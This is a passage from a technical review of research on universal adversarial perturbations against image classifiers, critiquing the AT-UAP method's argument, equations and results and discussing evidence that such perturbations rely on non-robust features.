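4. A universal perturbation that is robust and dominant should therefore resist instance-specific perturbations.
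5. In practice, attackers optimise universal perturbations on limited data, so the patterns still contain some non-robust features.
6. Adding instance-specific perturbations to the training images should destroy those features and leave a more dominant pattern.

Li and colleagues call the fourth step "reasonable to assume" and give no separate evidence for it. For the first step they rely mainly on Zhang and colleagues, who claim only that universal perturbations are robust to the influence of images. The second step comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who show that a small fitted perturbation can reverse the correlation between a non-robust feature and the label. This extends naturally to the claim that if a perturbation works through such features, another can reverse them again.

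That extension creates a problem for the conclusion because universal perturbations work mostly through features that are non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The second step therefore implies that an opposing instance-specific perturbation will undo a universal one. The argument reaches the opposite conclusion only because "robust" means "independent of the image" in the first step and "hard to destroy with a small perturbation" in the third.

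The argument also omits the size of the counter-perturbation. As in the cat-and-dog model, a universal perturbation that withstands a small one may fail against a larger one.

Finally, the sixth step reverses the fourth step's inference from dominance to resistance. It says that training against instance-specific perturbations should make a pattern more dominant. Even if it does, the pattern's resistance still depends on the fourth step, which is untested.

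### The AT-UAP algorithm

AT-UAP alternates between an inner step, which alters the images, and an outer step, which updates the universal perturbation $\delta$. With real photographs, each of its 1,000 iterations works like this:

1. Draw a batch of 32 training images with their correct labels.
2. Alter each image in ten small steps that make the network more confident of the correct label. Each step scales the gradient to unit length, adds it to a running sum of earlier gradients, and moves the image a tenth of the inner budget $\varepsilon_2$ in the direction of that sum.
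3. Add the current $\delta$ to the altered images and compute how the loss responds to changes in $\delta$.
4. Update $\delta$ with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, so that the correct label becomes less likely.
5. Clip every value of $\delta$ to at most 10 brightness levels in either direction.

The inner step pushes each photograph towards its correct label, even though Li and colleagues call the altered images adversarial examples. The network then classifies a picture of a parrot as a parrot with more confidence, so the inner perturbation counteracts the universal one. The inner perturbation is built from ten steps of length $\varepsilon_2/10$, so its $\ell_2$ norm cannot exceed $\varepsilon_2$ and it needs no separate projection.

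The method also works without photographs, starting from a uniform grey image with every pixel value at 127.5 and adding random noise of up to 16 levels. The inner step draws a random class for each image and alters the image until the network assigns it to that class. The results look meaningless to a person, but the network classifies them with high confidence. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to assume these patterns are typical non-robust features.

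**The logit loss.** Both steps use the negative logit of the label,

$$L_\ell(x,y)=-\,l_y(x),$$

where $l_y(x)$ is the score the network gives to class $y$. The inner step lowers this loss and the outer step raises it. The more common cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to class $y$, and its gradient with respect to $l_y$ is $p_y-1$. On an image that the network still classifies correctly with 99% confidence, that gradient has a size of only 0.01. On an image where the correct class has dropped to 1%, it is 0.99. Cross-entropy would thus concentrate the outer update on images that $\delta$ already fools, whereas the logit loss gives every image's correct logit the same weight. Li and colleagues also object that cross-entropy takes in the logits of all classes, which they say lowers fooling ratios.

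**The consistency regularizer.** A second term encourages the network to respond to all perturbed images in the same way. Take the logit vectors of the $m$ perturbed images in a batch, scale each to length 1, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$. The term is

$$L_c=\log\det(A^{\top}A).$$

The determinant is the squared volume that the $m$ vectors span. For two images it equals $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their logit vectors. $L_c$ has its maximum of 0 when the vectors are perpendicular, and falls to about $-0.29$ at a cosine of 0.5 and about $-3.9$ at 0.99. Minimizing $L_c$ therefore pulls the logit vectors towards a common direction. The dominant patterns of Ye and colleagues have a similar effect, by matching each perturbed image's output to that of the pattern alone. The regularizer has a weight of 0.05.

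A strong inner perturbation at the start can make it hard for the optimisation to converge, so without photographs the inner budget begins at 14 and grows to 20. With photographs, it stays at 4.

### A gap between the objective and the updates

The objective is a maximum over universal perturbations of a minimum over instance-specific ones. With $\eta$ for the instance-specific perturbation and $\varepsilon_1$ for the universal bound, it is in effect

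$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_1}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\eta\|_2\le\varepsilon_2}L\big(f(x+\eta+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner minimum includes $\delta$, so the best $\eta$ is adaptive and counteracts the current universal perturbation most effectively. A pattern that scored well on this objective would be resistant on the training images in a strong sense, since no counter-perturbation within the budget could counteract it much.

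The update equations solve an easier problem. They compute the gradient for the inner step at the altered image alone, without $\delta$:

$$\eta_x\approx\arg\min_{\|\eta\|_2\le\varepsilon_2}L\big(f(x+\eta),y\big).$$

Only afterwards does the outer step add $\delta$ and maximise $L(f(x+\eta_x+\delta),y)$. The counter-perturbation is therefore non-adaptive.

For any $\delta$, the two versions satisfy

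$$\min_{\|\eta\|_2\le\varepsilon_2}L\big(f(x+\eta+\delta),y\big)\ \le\ L\big(f(x+\eta_x+\delta),y\big),$$

so a universal perturbation can defeat every $\eta_x$ and still fail against a counter-perturbation computed with knowledge of it.

The difference disappears in a linear model, where the gradient is the same at every point, so $\eta_x$ is already the best possible counter-perturbation. In such a model, the best universal pattern is always $\varepsilon_1$ times the signs of the weights, however much the inner step has altered the images, so training against counter-perturbations would not change the pattern or its resistance. Any resistance that AT-UAP adds must therefore come from the nonlinearity of deep networks, which also makes $\eta_x$ weaker than an adaptive counter-perturbation.

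The printed formulas contain other inconsistencies. The inner update reverses the sign of the gradient and then subtracts the result, which would raise the loss instead of lowering it. The outer step maximises $L_\ell+\lambda L_c$, where $\lambda$ is the regularizer's weight. This would push the logit vectors apart, although according to the text the method minimises $L_c$. The formula for the growing budget caps it at the universal bound of 10, which is below the starting value of 14. With the inner budget of 20 as the cap, the formula makes sense, and the budget reaches 20 after only 50 of the 1,000 iterations.

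These are probably mistakes in the write-up, since the description in words is coherent. Still, they make the equations an unreliable guide to what Li and colleagues ran, including whether the inner step used $\delta$. This could be checked in the code they have released.

### The size of the inner perturbation

The code would also show the pixel scale of the inner budget. The values 4 and 20 are $\ell_2$ lengths, but the paper doesn't give their scale. The table shows what they would mean for a 224-by-224 colour image. The last column compares them with the longest universal perturbation that the bound of 10 allows, which has an $\ell_2$ length of about 3,900 on the 0-to-255 scale.

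| Inner budget | Pixel scale | Typical change per value, in levels of 255 | Share of the universal perturbation's maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (photographs) | 0 to 255 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 4 (photographs) | 0 to 1 | 2.6 | 26% |
| 20 (no photographs) | 0 to 255 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 20 (no photographs) | 0 to 1 | 13 | 131% |

Li and colleagues give every other pixel quantity on the 0-to-255 scale, including the universal bound, the grey value and the starting noise. On that scale, however, the inner perturbation would have a length of only 20, while the starting noise used when there are no photographs has a length of about 3,600. It is hard to believe that such a small change could make the network assign the noise to a random class with high confidence.

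The learning rates give mixed evidence about whether the scale is 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. Adam changes each value by at most roughly the learning rate per step. With photographs, the rate is 0.005, the same as Zhang and colleagues used. On the 0-to-255 scale, 1,000 such steps would cover only about 5 levels, half of the allowed range, so the 0-to-1 scale is more plausible. Without photographs, the rate is 0.5, which suits the 0-to-255 scale better.

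The units matter for any claim about resistance. If the budget of 4 is on the 0-to-255 scale, AT-UAP trained its best patterns against counter-perturbations a thousand times shorter than the patterns could be. Even if the budget is in the larger units, the counter-perturbations were at most about a quarter of the patterns' maximum length.

### Fooling ratios with real photographs

Li and colleagues tested the universal perturbations on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives fooling ratios in per cent, which for AT-UAP are means over five runs. The only figure in it that I computed is the average for Gaussian noise.

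| Images used for optimisation | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Zhang and colleagues) | 96.17 | 88.94 | 94.30 | 94.98 | 90.08 | 92.89 |
| With Gaussian noise | 96.26 | 89.13 | 94.49 | 95.35 | 90.46 | 93.14 |
| With inner step, no regularizer | 96.59 | 90.35 | 96.94 | 97.11 | 90.78 | 94.35 |
| With inner step and regularizer | 97.01 | 90.82 | 97.51 | 97.56 | 91.52 | 94.88 |

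The full method beats the perturbations of Zhang and colleagues by 2.0 points on average. The gain is largest on the two VGG networks and only 0.8 points on AlexNet. On GoogLeNet, the strongest earlier method was NAG at 90.37%, and the full method leads it by less than half a point. The standard deviations over the five runs range from 0.04 to 0.78 points, so the average gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

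The comparison with Zhang and colleagues doesn't isolate the inner step, because the two methods also use different losses. Zhang's untargeted loss compares the correct logit with the highest other logit and stops once the image is misclassified by a set margin. The logit loss keeps lowering the correct logit. A fairer baseline would use the logit loss on clean photographs, but Li and colleagues don't report a fooling ratio for that baseline.

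The Gaussian-noise control, which replaces the fitted inner perturbation with random noise of the same $\ell_2$ norm, comes close to this baseline. The noise is weak on either pixel scale. Even at 2.6 levels per value, the larger of the two possibilities, it is about a tenth as strong as the noise in Zhang and colleagues' experiment that left a photograph's logits at a correlation of 0.91. The control therefore amounts to training on almost clean photographs, and its average of 93.1% is close to Zhang's 92.9%.

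It is unclear whether the control included the consistency regularizer. If it did not, the matching AT-UAP average is 94.35% and the fitted perturbations add 1.2 points. If it did, the matching average is 94.88% and they add 1.7 points. On AlexNet and ResNet-152, the smaller estimate is only 0.3 points, which is about one or two standard deviations.

A gain of 1.2 to 1.7 points is more impressive than it sounds this close to the maximum, because it reduces the share of images that withstand the pattern from 6.9% to between 5.1% and 5.6%. Fitted perturbations evidently help more than random ones of the same size. But the gain is on ordinary images, so it could come from better generalisation to new photographs without any increase in resistance.

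### Fooling ratios without photographs

The inner step makes a much larger difference when there are no photographs. The table again gives fooling ratios in per cent. AAA is an earlier method that first generates synthetic images for each class.

| Images used for optimisation | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 72.07 | 35.83 | 51.14 | 40.49 | 26.14 | 45.13 |
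| Gaussian noise | 56.80 | 24.27 | 30.56 | 27.75 | 19.47 | 31.77 |
| AAA | 89.04 | 75.28 | 71.59 | 72.84 | 60.72 | 73.89 |
| Inner step, no regularizer | 96.29 | 80.08 | 93.67 | 92.08 | 71.26 | 86.68 |
| Inner step and regularizer | 96.66 | 82.60 | 94.50 | 92.85 | 73.15 | 87.95 |

Replacing the fitted perturbations with Gaussian noise lowers the average from about 87% to 32%. On AlexNet and VGG-16, AT-UAP without photographs does slightly better than Zhang and colleagues did with the ImageNet training set.

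This result supports training against instance-specific perturbations less strongly than it first appears to, because the inner step has a different purpose here. It fills each grey image with features that the network associates with some class. Without them, a grey image contains nothing that the universal perturbation must override, so a pattern optimised on grey images can fail on photographs, as Zhang's white-image pattern did. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, saying that grey images and random noise lack diversity and have no feature-level connection to the training data.

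Ordinary photographs can supply such content without any inner step. Zhang and colleagues optimised targeted perturbations on unaltered COCO photographs, and their fooling ratios on the same five networks average 86.1%, almost the same as AT-UAP's 86.7% without the regularizer. The losses differ, however, and Zhang's figures are averages over eight target classes. The large gap between fitted perturbations and noise therefore mostly reflects the value of images with recognisable features, and is poor evidence that the resulting patterns are hard to counteract.

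Li and colleagues point out that their universal perturbations look more meaningful than the noise-like instance-specific ones, and take this as a sign of a more robust and dominant feature. The patterns' appearance adds little support for the claim of resistance, because it does not show whether a second perturbation can cancel their effect.

### Changes in logit correlation

Li and colleagues test dominance more directly by computing the Pearson correlation between the logits for the perturbed image and those for the universal perturbation alone. They average this correlation over all 50,000 validation images, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported results only for single photographs.

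| Images used for optimisation | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Photographs with inner step | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| The same, with regularizer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Plain grey | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Grey with inner step | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
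| The same, with regularizer | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Even patterns optimised on clean photographs have average correlations between 0.55 and 0.74, so the link that Zhang and colleagues found in a few examples holds across a large test set. AT-UAP raises the correlation on every network. On VGG-16 it rises from 0.74 to 0.84 for patterns optimised with photographs and from 0.40 to 0.81 for those optimised without them.

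With photographs, only about half of the average increase in correlation comes from the inner step. On ResNet-152, the inner step by itself leaves the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.63. The rest of the average increase comes from the regularizer, which directly rewards similar logit vectors for different perturbed images. If all those vectors point in nearly the same direction, the vector for the pattern alone probably does too. The regularizer therefore optimises something close to the correlation itself, so an increase is weak evidence of any further property.

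There is no corresponding average for the correlation between the perturbed image and the clean image. Dominance depends on which of the two correlations is larger, so these figures show that the universal perturbation's influence grew, but not how often it exceeded the image's.

The correlation is also only a rough guide to the fooling ratio. On VGG-16, the full method without photographs has a slightly higher correlation than the version with photographs but no regularizer (0.81 against 0.80), yet its fooling ratio is lower (94.5% against 96.9%). On ResNet-152, the full method's correlations with and without photographs differ by only 0.05, while the fooling ratios are 91.5% and 73.2%. Since the correlation predicts success on ordinary images this loosely, it is a poor substitute for measuring success against counter-perturbations.

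### The missing test of resistance

Li and colleagues reason that if a universal perturbation can fool a model on images whose non-robust features the inner step has reinforced, it must be more robust and dominant. They report how often it fools the model on ordinary validation images, but they give no fooling ratio for images that carry both a universal and an instance-specific perturbation.

The missing number would have been easy to obtain, because the optimisation already runs the network on images with both perturbations in each of its 1,000 iterations. To measure resistance to non-adaptive counter-perturbations, one could apply the same inner step to the validation images, add the finished universal perturbation and count the remaining errors. To measure resistance to adaptive ones, the case the written objective describes, one could recompute the inner perturbation with $\delta$ present.

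Such a test would need a range of inner budgets, because almost any pattern will withstand a small enough counter-perturbation. It would also need a comparison with a universal perturbation optimised on clean photographs. Without this comparison, a high success rate could mean that all universal perturbations withstand counter-perturbations of that size, whether or not they were trained against them.

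The fooling ratio alone would not be enough for this test, since it counts any change from the original label. Suppose a universal perturbation changes an image's predicted label from parrot to sea lion, and a counter-perturbation then changes it to macaw. The image still counts as fooled, although the label caused by the universal perturbation is gone. Reporting how often the correct label returns and how often the universal perturbation's label remains would distinguish complete recovery from partial recovery.

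## The case that universal perturbations rest on non-robust features

The argument for resistance assumes that universal perturbations are robust features. To find out which features these perturbations exploit, Park and colleagues compared them with instance-specific perturbations of the same size. The universal perturbations looked more like the target class and were less affected by shifts, but a new network trained on them learned far less about real images. The researchers conclude that universal perturbations exploit non-robust features but carry much less useful signal than instance-specific perturbations.

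All the attacks are targeted, and most of the experiments use ImageNet-M10, a dataset with ten broad classes such as "bird", "truck" and "fungus", each combining six ImageNet classes. The network is a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, which labels 95.7% of unaltered test images correctly. The usual bound on a perturbation is an $\ell_2$ length of 6, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each colour value by about 4 levels out of 255.

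### Patches that look like the target class

When magnified, a universal perturbation towards "bird" contains shapes like birds' heads, while an instance-specific one towards the same class looks like noise. The shapes might be irrelevant to the network, so Park and colleagues measured which parts of the pattern affect it. They cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from each pattern, added each patch alone to test images, and recorded how often the network predicted the target. Under an $\ell_2$ bound, some patches have much larger norms than others, so they scaled every patch up to the largest norm before adding it.

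The most successful patches also looked most like the target class, under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ bounds. Park and colleagues judged the likeness by eye, so they may have seen what they hoped to see. They also hand-picked the clearest examples when they showed patterns for the full ImageNet. They did not run the patch test on CIFAR-10, where the recognisable part seems to fill most of the pattern.

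The unrecognisable areas also contribute to the attack. Park and colleagues blanked out the weakest patches of $\ell_\infty$ perturbations or replaced them with copies of the strongest. The success rate fell in both cases, so patches that do little by themselves must add to the effect when combined with the rest.

### Why universal perturbations tolerate shifts

For the shift test, Park and colleagues used 256 test images and shifted the perturbations in steps of four pixels, wrapping whatever left one side of the image around to the other. They applied each instance-specific perturbation to the image it was made for. Only the universal perturbations still had an effect after shifts of more than eight pixels.

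They explain this with a symmetry argument. Let $T$ shift an image and $T^{-1}$ shift it back. If $x$ is an ordinary photograph, so is $T(x)$, and a universal perturbation $\delta$ should therefore produce the target $t$ on $T(x)$ too. If the network also gives an image the same label after a shift, then

$$t=f\big(T(x)+\delta\big)=f\big(T^{-1}(T(x)+\delta)\big)=f\big(x+T^{-1}(\delta)\big).$$

The shifted pattern $T^{-1}(\delta)$ thus works on $x$, and since $T$ can be any shift, so does every other shifted copy. (The original derivation has $T(\delta)$ in the last term, but this makes no difference when the argument covers shifts in all directions.) The first step fails for an instance-specific perturbation, because it is not optimised to work on $T(x)$. Real networks and photographs have this symmetry only approximately, which would explain why universal perturbations lose some of their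 effect when shifted.

If the argument is right, tolerance of shifts follows from universality and is not separate evidence that the pattern uses more robust features. The tolerance should extend to other changes that turn one ordinary photograph into another, but it doesn't extend to a counter-perturbation, because a photograph with a pattern fitted to oppose $\delta$ is no longer ordinary.

Instance-specific perturbations are also less fragile than the shift test suggests. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to whole perturbed images, so the perturbation moved with the image. The network still predicted the target class 95.1% of the time. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a bound of 16 brightness levels and a network trained with the same kinds of changes, so it is only loosely comparable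 to the shift test. Still, the result suggests that an instance-specific perturbation fails in the shift test mainly because it no longer lines up with its image.

### Training a network on universal perturbations

To measure how much useful signal the patterns carry, Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with universal perturbations:

1. Draw a random target class for a batch of training images.
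2. Compute a universal perturbation towards that class and add it to every image in the batch.
3. Keep the images that the original network now assigns to the target, and store them under that label.
4. Train a new ResNet-18 on the stored images and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

The third step is needed because a universal perturbation fails on some images. To keep the comparison fair, they reduced the instance-specific dataset to the size of the universal one. They also balanced the labels so that an image's original class did not predict its new one. The table shows the accuracy on real test images, where guessing would give 10%.

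| Dataset and bound | Trained on instance-specific perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, $\ell_2\le 6$ | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, $\ell_\infty\le 8/255$ | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2\le 1$ | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations raised test accuracy above chance by between a fifth and a quarter as much as instance-specific ones did. Both sets of results are the best from a grid of training settings, chosen by test accuracy. This selection slightly inflates both, but it can't explain a gap of 40 to 50 points.

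All images in a batch shared one pattern, so the new network could have fitted its training data by memorising patterns, without learning anything about birds or trucks. But when Park and colleagues increased the number of distinct patterns, accuracy rose only marginally. Making the patterns look more different from one another also had little effect.

Park and colleagues suspect that universal perturbations towards the same class have much the same content however they are computed. Patterns from different starting points looked alike, and a penalty that pushed them apart mostly rearranged the same shapes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had taken the small inner products between their perturbations as a sign of diversity. Park and colleagues doubt that inner products between pixel values are the right measure, and the shift test supports their doubt, because a pattern and its shifted copy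 can be nearly perpendicular as vectors despite containing the same shapes and having a similar effect.

### The signal fades as the base set grows

The gap raises the question of when an instance-specific perturbation becomes universal. Park and colleagues optimised patterns over base sets of different sizes and ran the relabelling experiment on each.

| Images in the base set | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
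|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real test images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy drops when the base set grows from one image to two, stays level up to eight and then falls sharply. The patterns only begin to look clearly like the target class at about 64 images, well after most of the signal has gone, so likeness and signal don't simply trade off against each other.

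The lower accuracy with two images does not seem to arise because each image gets only half of the allowed perturbation length. Park and colleagues computed instance-specific perturbations with half the bound, an $\ell_2$ length of 3. A network trained on them reached 76.6%, slightly more than with the full bound and almost 20 points more than with perturbations of length 6 computed for two images at once. Park and colleagues conclude that optimising over several images produces a different kind of perturbation, perhaps because it has to interact with different non-robust features in each image.

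The control is convincing for two images but less so for 16. An equal split among 16 would leave each image a perturbation of length less than 0.4, and the control did not include perturbations that small. The steepest part of the decline could still be partly due to too small a budget.

The variety of the images matters less than their number. Accuracy was 23.2% when the base set contained images from random classes, 23.9% when they all came from a single class, and 27.1% when they all came from one original ImageNet class, such as a single breed of dog. A pattern computed from many altered copies of one photograph still resembled its target class, though less clearly.

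### Weaker transfer to other networks

Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations transfer between networks because the networks learn the same non-robust features from the same data. If so, poor transfer suggests that a perturbation uses few shared features. Park and colleagues computed universal and instance-specific perturbations on one ResNet-18 and tested them on a second ResNet-18 and a VGG16. They counted only images on which the attack had worked on the first network, so the lower success rate of universal perturbations did not bias the comparison. For every target class, universal perturbations produced that class less often than instance-specific ones on both new networks.

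This agrees with the relabelling results, but transfer is only an indirect measure of non-robust features. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) computed instance-specific perturbations on networks with different amounts of adversarial training. Targeted attacks rarely transferred from an ordinary network but transferred far better from a slightly robust one. The features that networks share most may therefore be the more robust ones. If so, universal perturbations might transfer weakly because they exploit peculiarities of one network, not because they make little use of non-robust features in general.

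Crawford and colleagues separate those two possibilities for instance-specific perturbations. They call a perturbation an "adversarial bug" if it fools one network but hardly changes the output of four others, trained the same way from different random starting weights. When they built adversarial bugs and used them to repeat the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, the new network reached 11.3% accuracy, close to chance. With ordinary perturbations it reached 62.0%, in line with the original result.

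The 23% for universal perturbations lies between these values, nearer to the bugs. But bugs are also fragile. After random crops, flips and similar changes, the network returned to the original label for 85.7% of them. Universal perturbations keep part of their effect even when only the pattern moves, so they don't fit the description of bugs well. Applying the four-network test to universal perturbations would be a better check than comparing accuracies across experiments.

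### Could robust features explain the remaining signal?

An accuracy of 23% to 27% is low enough to raise doubts about whether universal perturbations use non-robust features at all. Park and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 with random, untrained feature layers reaches more than 30% when only its final layer is trained on the data. Leaked robust features, which Gabriel Goh had measured for instance-specific perturbations, might explain the entire result.

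The best test repeats the harder version of the experiment, in which the target is the next class in the list, so relying on robust features lowers accuracy. The new network still reached up to 19.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 26.5% with random targets under the same $\ell_\infty$ bound. Some of the signal must therefore come from non-robust features.

They also tried to estimate the size of the leak. They took networks already trained on ImageNet-M10 and retrained only the final layer on the images with universal perturbations and wrong labels. If the useful signal were robust, the features of an adversarially trained network should pick it up best.

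| Source of the frozen features | Accuracy on real test images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 36.9% |
| Ordinary network, different starting weights | 35.0% |
| Ordinary VGG16 | 26.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 22.3% |

The adversarially trained network did worst, at 22.3%, which again suggests that robust features do not fully explain the result. But that is still well above chance and only about 4 points below the 26.5% of the network trained from scratch. If 22.3% is taken as an upper limit on the effect of leaked robust features, they could account for roughly three quarters of the from-scratch network's gain over chance. The true share is probably smaller because adversarial training does not remove every non-robust feature. Park and colleagues' adversarially trained networks resisted attacks on only about 60% of images.

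### Amplifying the pattern

The relabelling tests leave open whether the recognisable shapes in universal perturbations are themselves slight changes to robust features. Park and colleagues tested this by multiplying a pattern by increasingly large factors and feeding the result to an adversarially trained network. If the original pattern raised that network's "bird" score by 0.2 by slightly changing robust features, ten times the pattern should raise it by about 2, and a large enough multiple should make the network predict "bird".

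The adversarially trained network did not react to a pattern computed on an ordinary network, at any scale tested, or to the pattern's most birdlike patches. The ordinary network predicted "bird" more and more often as the scale increased, and so did a second ordinary network trained separately.

The adversarially trained network does not ignore all universal perturbations. A perturbation computed on that network itself needed an $\ell_2$ length of 30, and the network reacted as the perturbation was scaled. The same perturbation also fooled the ordinary network, even after it was shrunk.

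This is the clearest evidence that the patterns rest on non-robust features, though the published test covers only one target class. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a reason why the network doesn't respond at all. During adversarial training, every feature that an attacker can flip adds to the loss, so the network does better without it. A network that no longer has the feature would not respond to it at any strength. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it comes from a simplified setting in which the network has to reproduce its input.

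The lack of response also complicates the finding that universal perturbations are "human-aligned". An amplified pattern looks to people something like a bird's head, yet a network that relies on visible features does not respond to it. Park and colleagues infer that some non-robust features are faint cues that people would recognise if they could see them.

### Dominant patterns with little useful signal

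These results are compatible with the finding that universal perturbations dominate the image. Park and colleagues call that analysis complementary to their own and consider their shift results consistent with it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues kept the network fixed and measured how far the pattern determines its output, whereas the relabelling experiment measures what a new network can learn from the pattern about real photographs. If an ordinary network reacts strongly to a texture that is only loosely related to birds, a pattern full of that texture can dominate its output even if a new network learns very little about birds from the pattern.

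The scaling test indicates that the features behind universal perturbations are non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The argument for resistance assumes that they are robust in that sense, so the test is evidence against one of its premises. The conclusion could still be true, because we can infer little from a network that has learned to ignore a pattern about whether a counter-perturbation can cancel that pattern in a network that responds to it.

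The evidence also covers a narrower range of perturbations than the dominance experiments do. Park and colleagues did not study untargeted perturbations, which seem to vary widely in how strongly they dominate. They did not try to reach the highest possible success rates, and they left out relabelling on the full ImageNet because it required too much computation. They also did not compute logit correlations for their patterns. Strongly dominant patterns, such as those of Ye and colleagues, might carry more useful signal than theirs, or less.

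### Non-robust features entangled with visible ones

Springer and colleagues suggest how a faint bird's head could be a non-robust feature, although such features usually look like noise. They distinguish non-robust features that respond to accidental regularities in a dataset from those that respond to small parts of something visible, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They call the second kind entangled with robust features. A network can recognise a dog from the texture of its nose, and a small perturbation can imitate that texture without drawing a dog.

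To find out whether networks learn entangled features, they trained classifiers on relabelled images in which only non-robust features predicted the label. They then tested the classifiers on images rebuilt so that, as far as possible, only the features of an adversarially trained network predicted the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers would score at chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they scored 21% to 23%.

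Leaked robust features could explain some of that result, so Springer and colleagues trained further classifiers for which the robust features indicated the wrong class. On CIFAR-10 these scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the chance level of 11.1%. The ImageNet result is good evidence of entanglement, provided the test images contained no independent non-robust features.

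That proviso is doubtful. Crawford and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt in the same way. Under an attack of 8 brightness levels, it classified 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used to make the images. Most of the successful attacks also changed the output of other networks trained on the same images, which suggests that they exploited non-robust features rather than quirks of one network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that such datasets still contain non-robust features and cite entanglement as the likely reason. If the two kinds of feature share patterns, nobody can build a dataset with only one kind, and a clean test of entanglement may be impossible.

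For universal perturbations, entanglement would explain why the best patches resemble their target but rely on features that a small change can reverse. Entanglement fits the scaling test less well. If a faint beak were a small part of a robust "bird" feature, one might expect a much stronger beak to make an adversarially trained network classify the image as a bird. Perhaps that network needs the shape of the whole bird, but neither group tested this.

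### Later disputes about non-robust features

Some critics accept the relabelling experiment but question whether non-robust features count as real features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help however a network is trained. They built training sets whose images contained either only a classifier's robust features or only its non-robust ones. On each set they trained networks in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of an image, by filling in hidden parts, and by removing noise. They then fitted a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 for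 robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Attacks also transferred well between differently built networks trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Taking the lowest of four scores is a strict standard, though, and a feature can still predict the label even if a network trained to remove noise does not use it. The results do not undermine the original claim for ordinary classifiers, the kind Park and colleagues tested, but they make it risky to assume that universal perturbations exploit the same features in networks trained without labels. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), by contrast, extends the account to medical scans.

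Crawford and colleagues instead object that the account covers only some attacks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful perturbations caused little change in the output of the other four networks when the bound was 3 brightness levels, but only 0.2% did at 8 levels. Such perturbations, or bugs, therefore matter mostly for very weak attacks. The bounds that Park and colleagues used on ImageNet-M10 are not especially small, which slightly supports their interpretation, although the figures above come from instance-specific perturbations and a different dataset.

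Another line of work attributes adversarial vulnerability to how networks represent features. A network often represents more features than its layers have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that an attacker can exploit this overlap by slightly activating many unrelated features, so that their side effects add up to evidence for the target class. They present this as one sufficient cause among others and as a complement to the data-based account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that superposition may be the main cause. On this view, the relabelling experiment works because adversarial perturbations contain mixtures of useful features.

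The theory does not yet explain why universal perturbations carry so much less signal. Stevinson and colleagues derive the best perturbation for a linear network that compresses its input with a matrix $W_e$ and then scores each class $c$ with a vector $w_c$. To move an image from class $s$ to class $t$, the best direction is

$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

The formula does not depend on the image $x$, so every image of class $s$ has the same best perturbation. A pattern optimised over a single class should then be as informative as an instance-specific one. But in Park and colleagues' experiments, single-class patterns gave an accuracy of 23.9%, compared with 74.5% for instance-specific ones. The difference must come from the nonlinearity of real networks, which makes the effect of a small change depend on the image it is added to.

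Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, provide evidence that natural non-robust cues depend on their surroundings in this way. They studied ImageNet photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right, about 4.3% of the validation set. Removing the fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer for 31.8% of these photographs, so in those images the detail had caused the error. To test whether the detail works like a universal perturbation, they transplanted it onto other photographs, replacing the detail already there. The network gave the original wrong answer in only 0.17% of pairs. When they put the detail back into its own photograph, the wrong answer returned 99.9% of the time.

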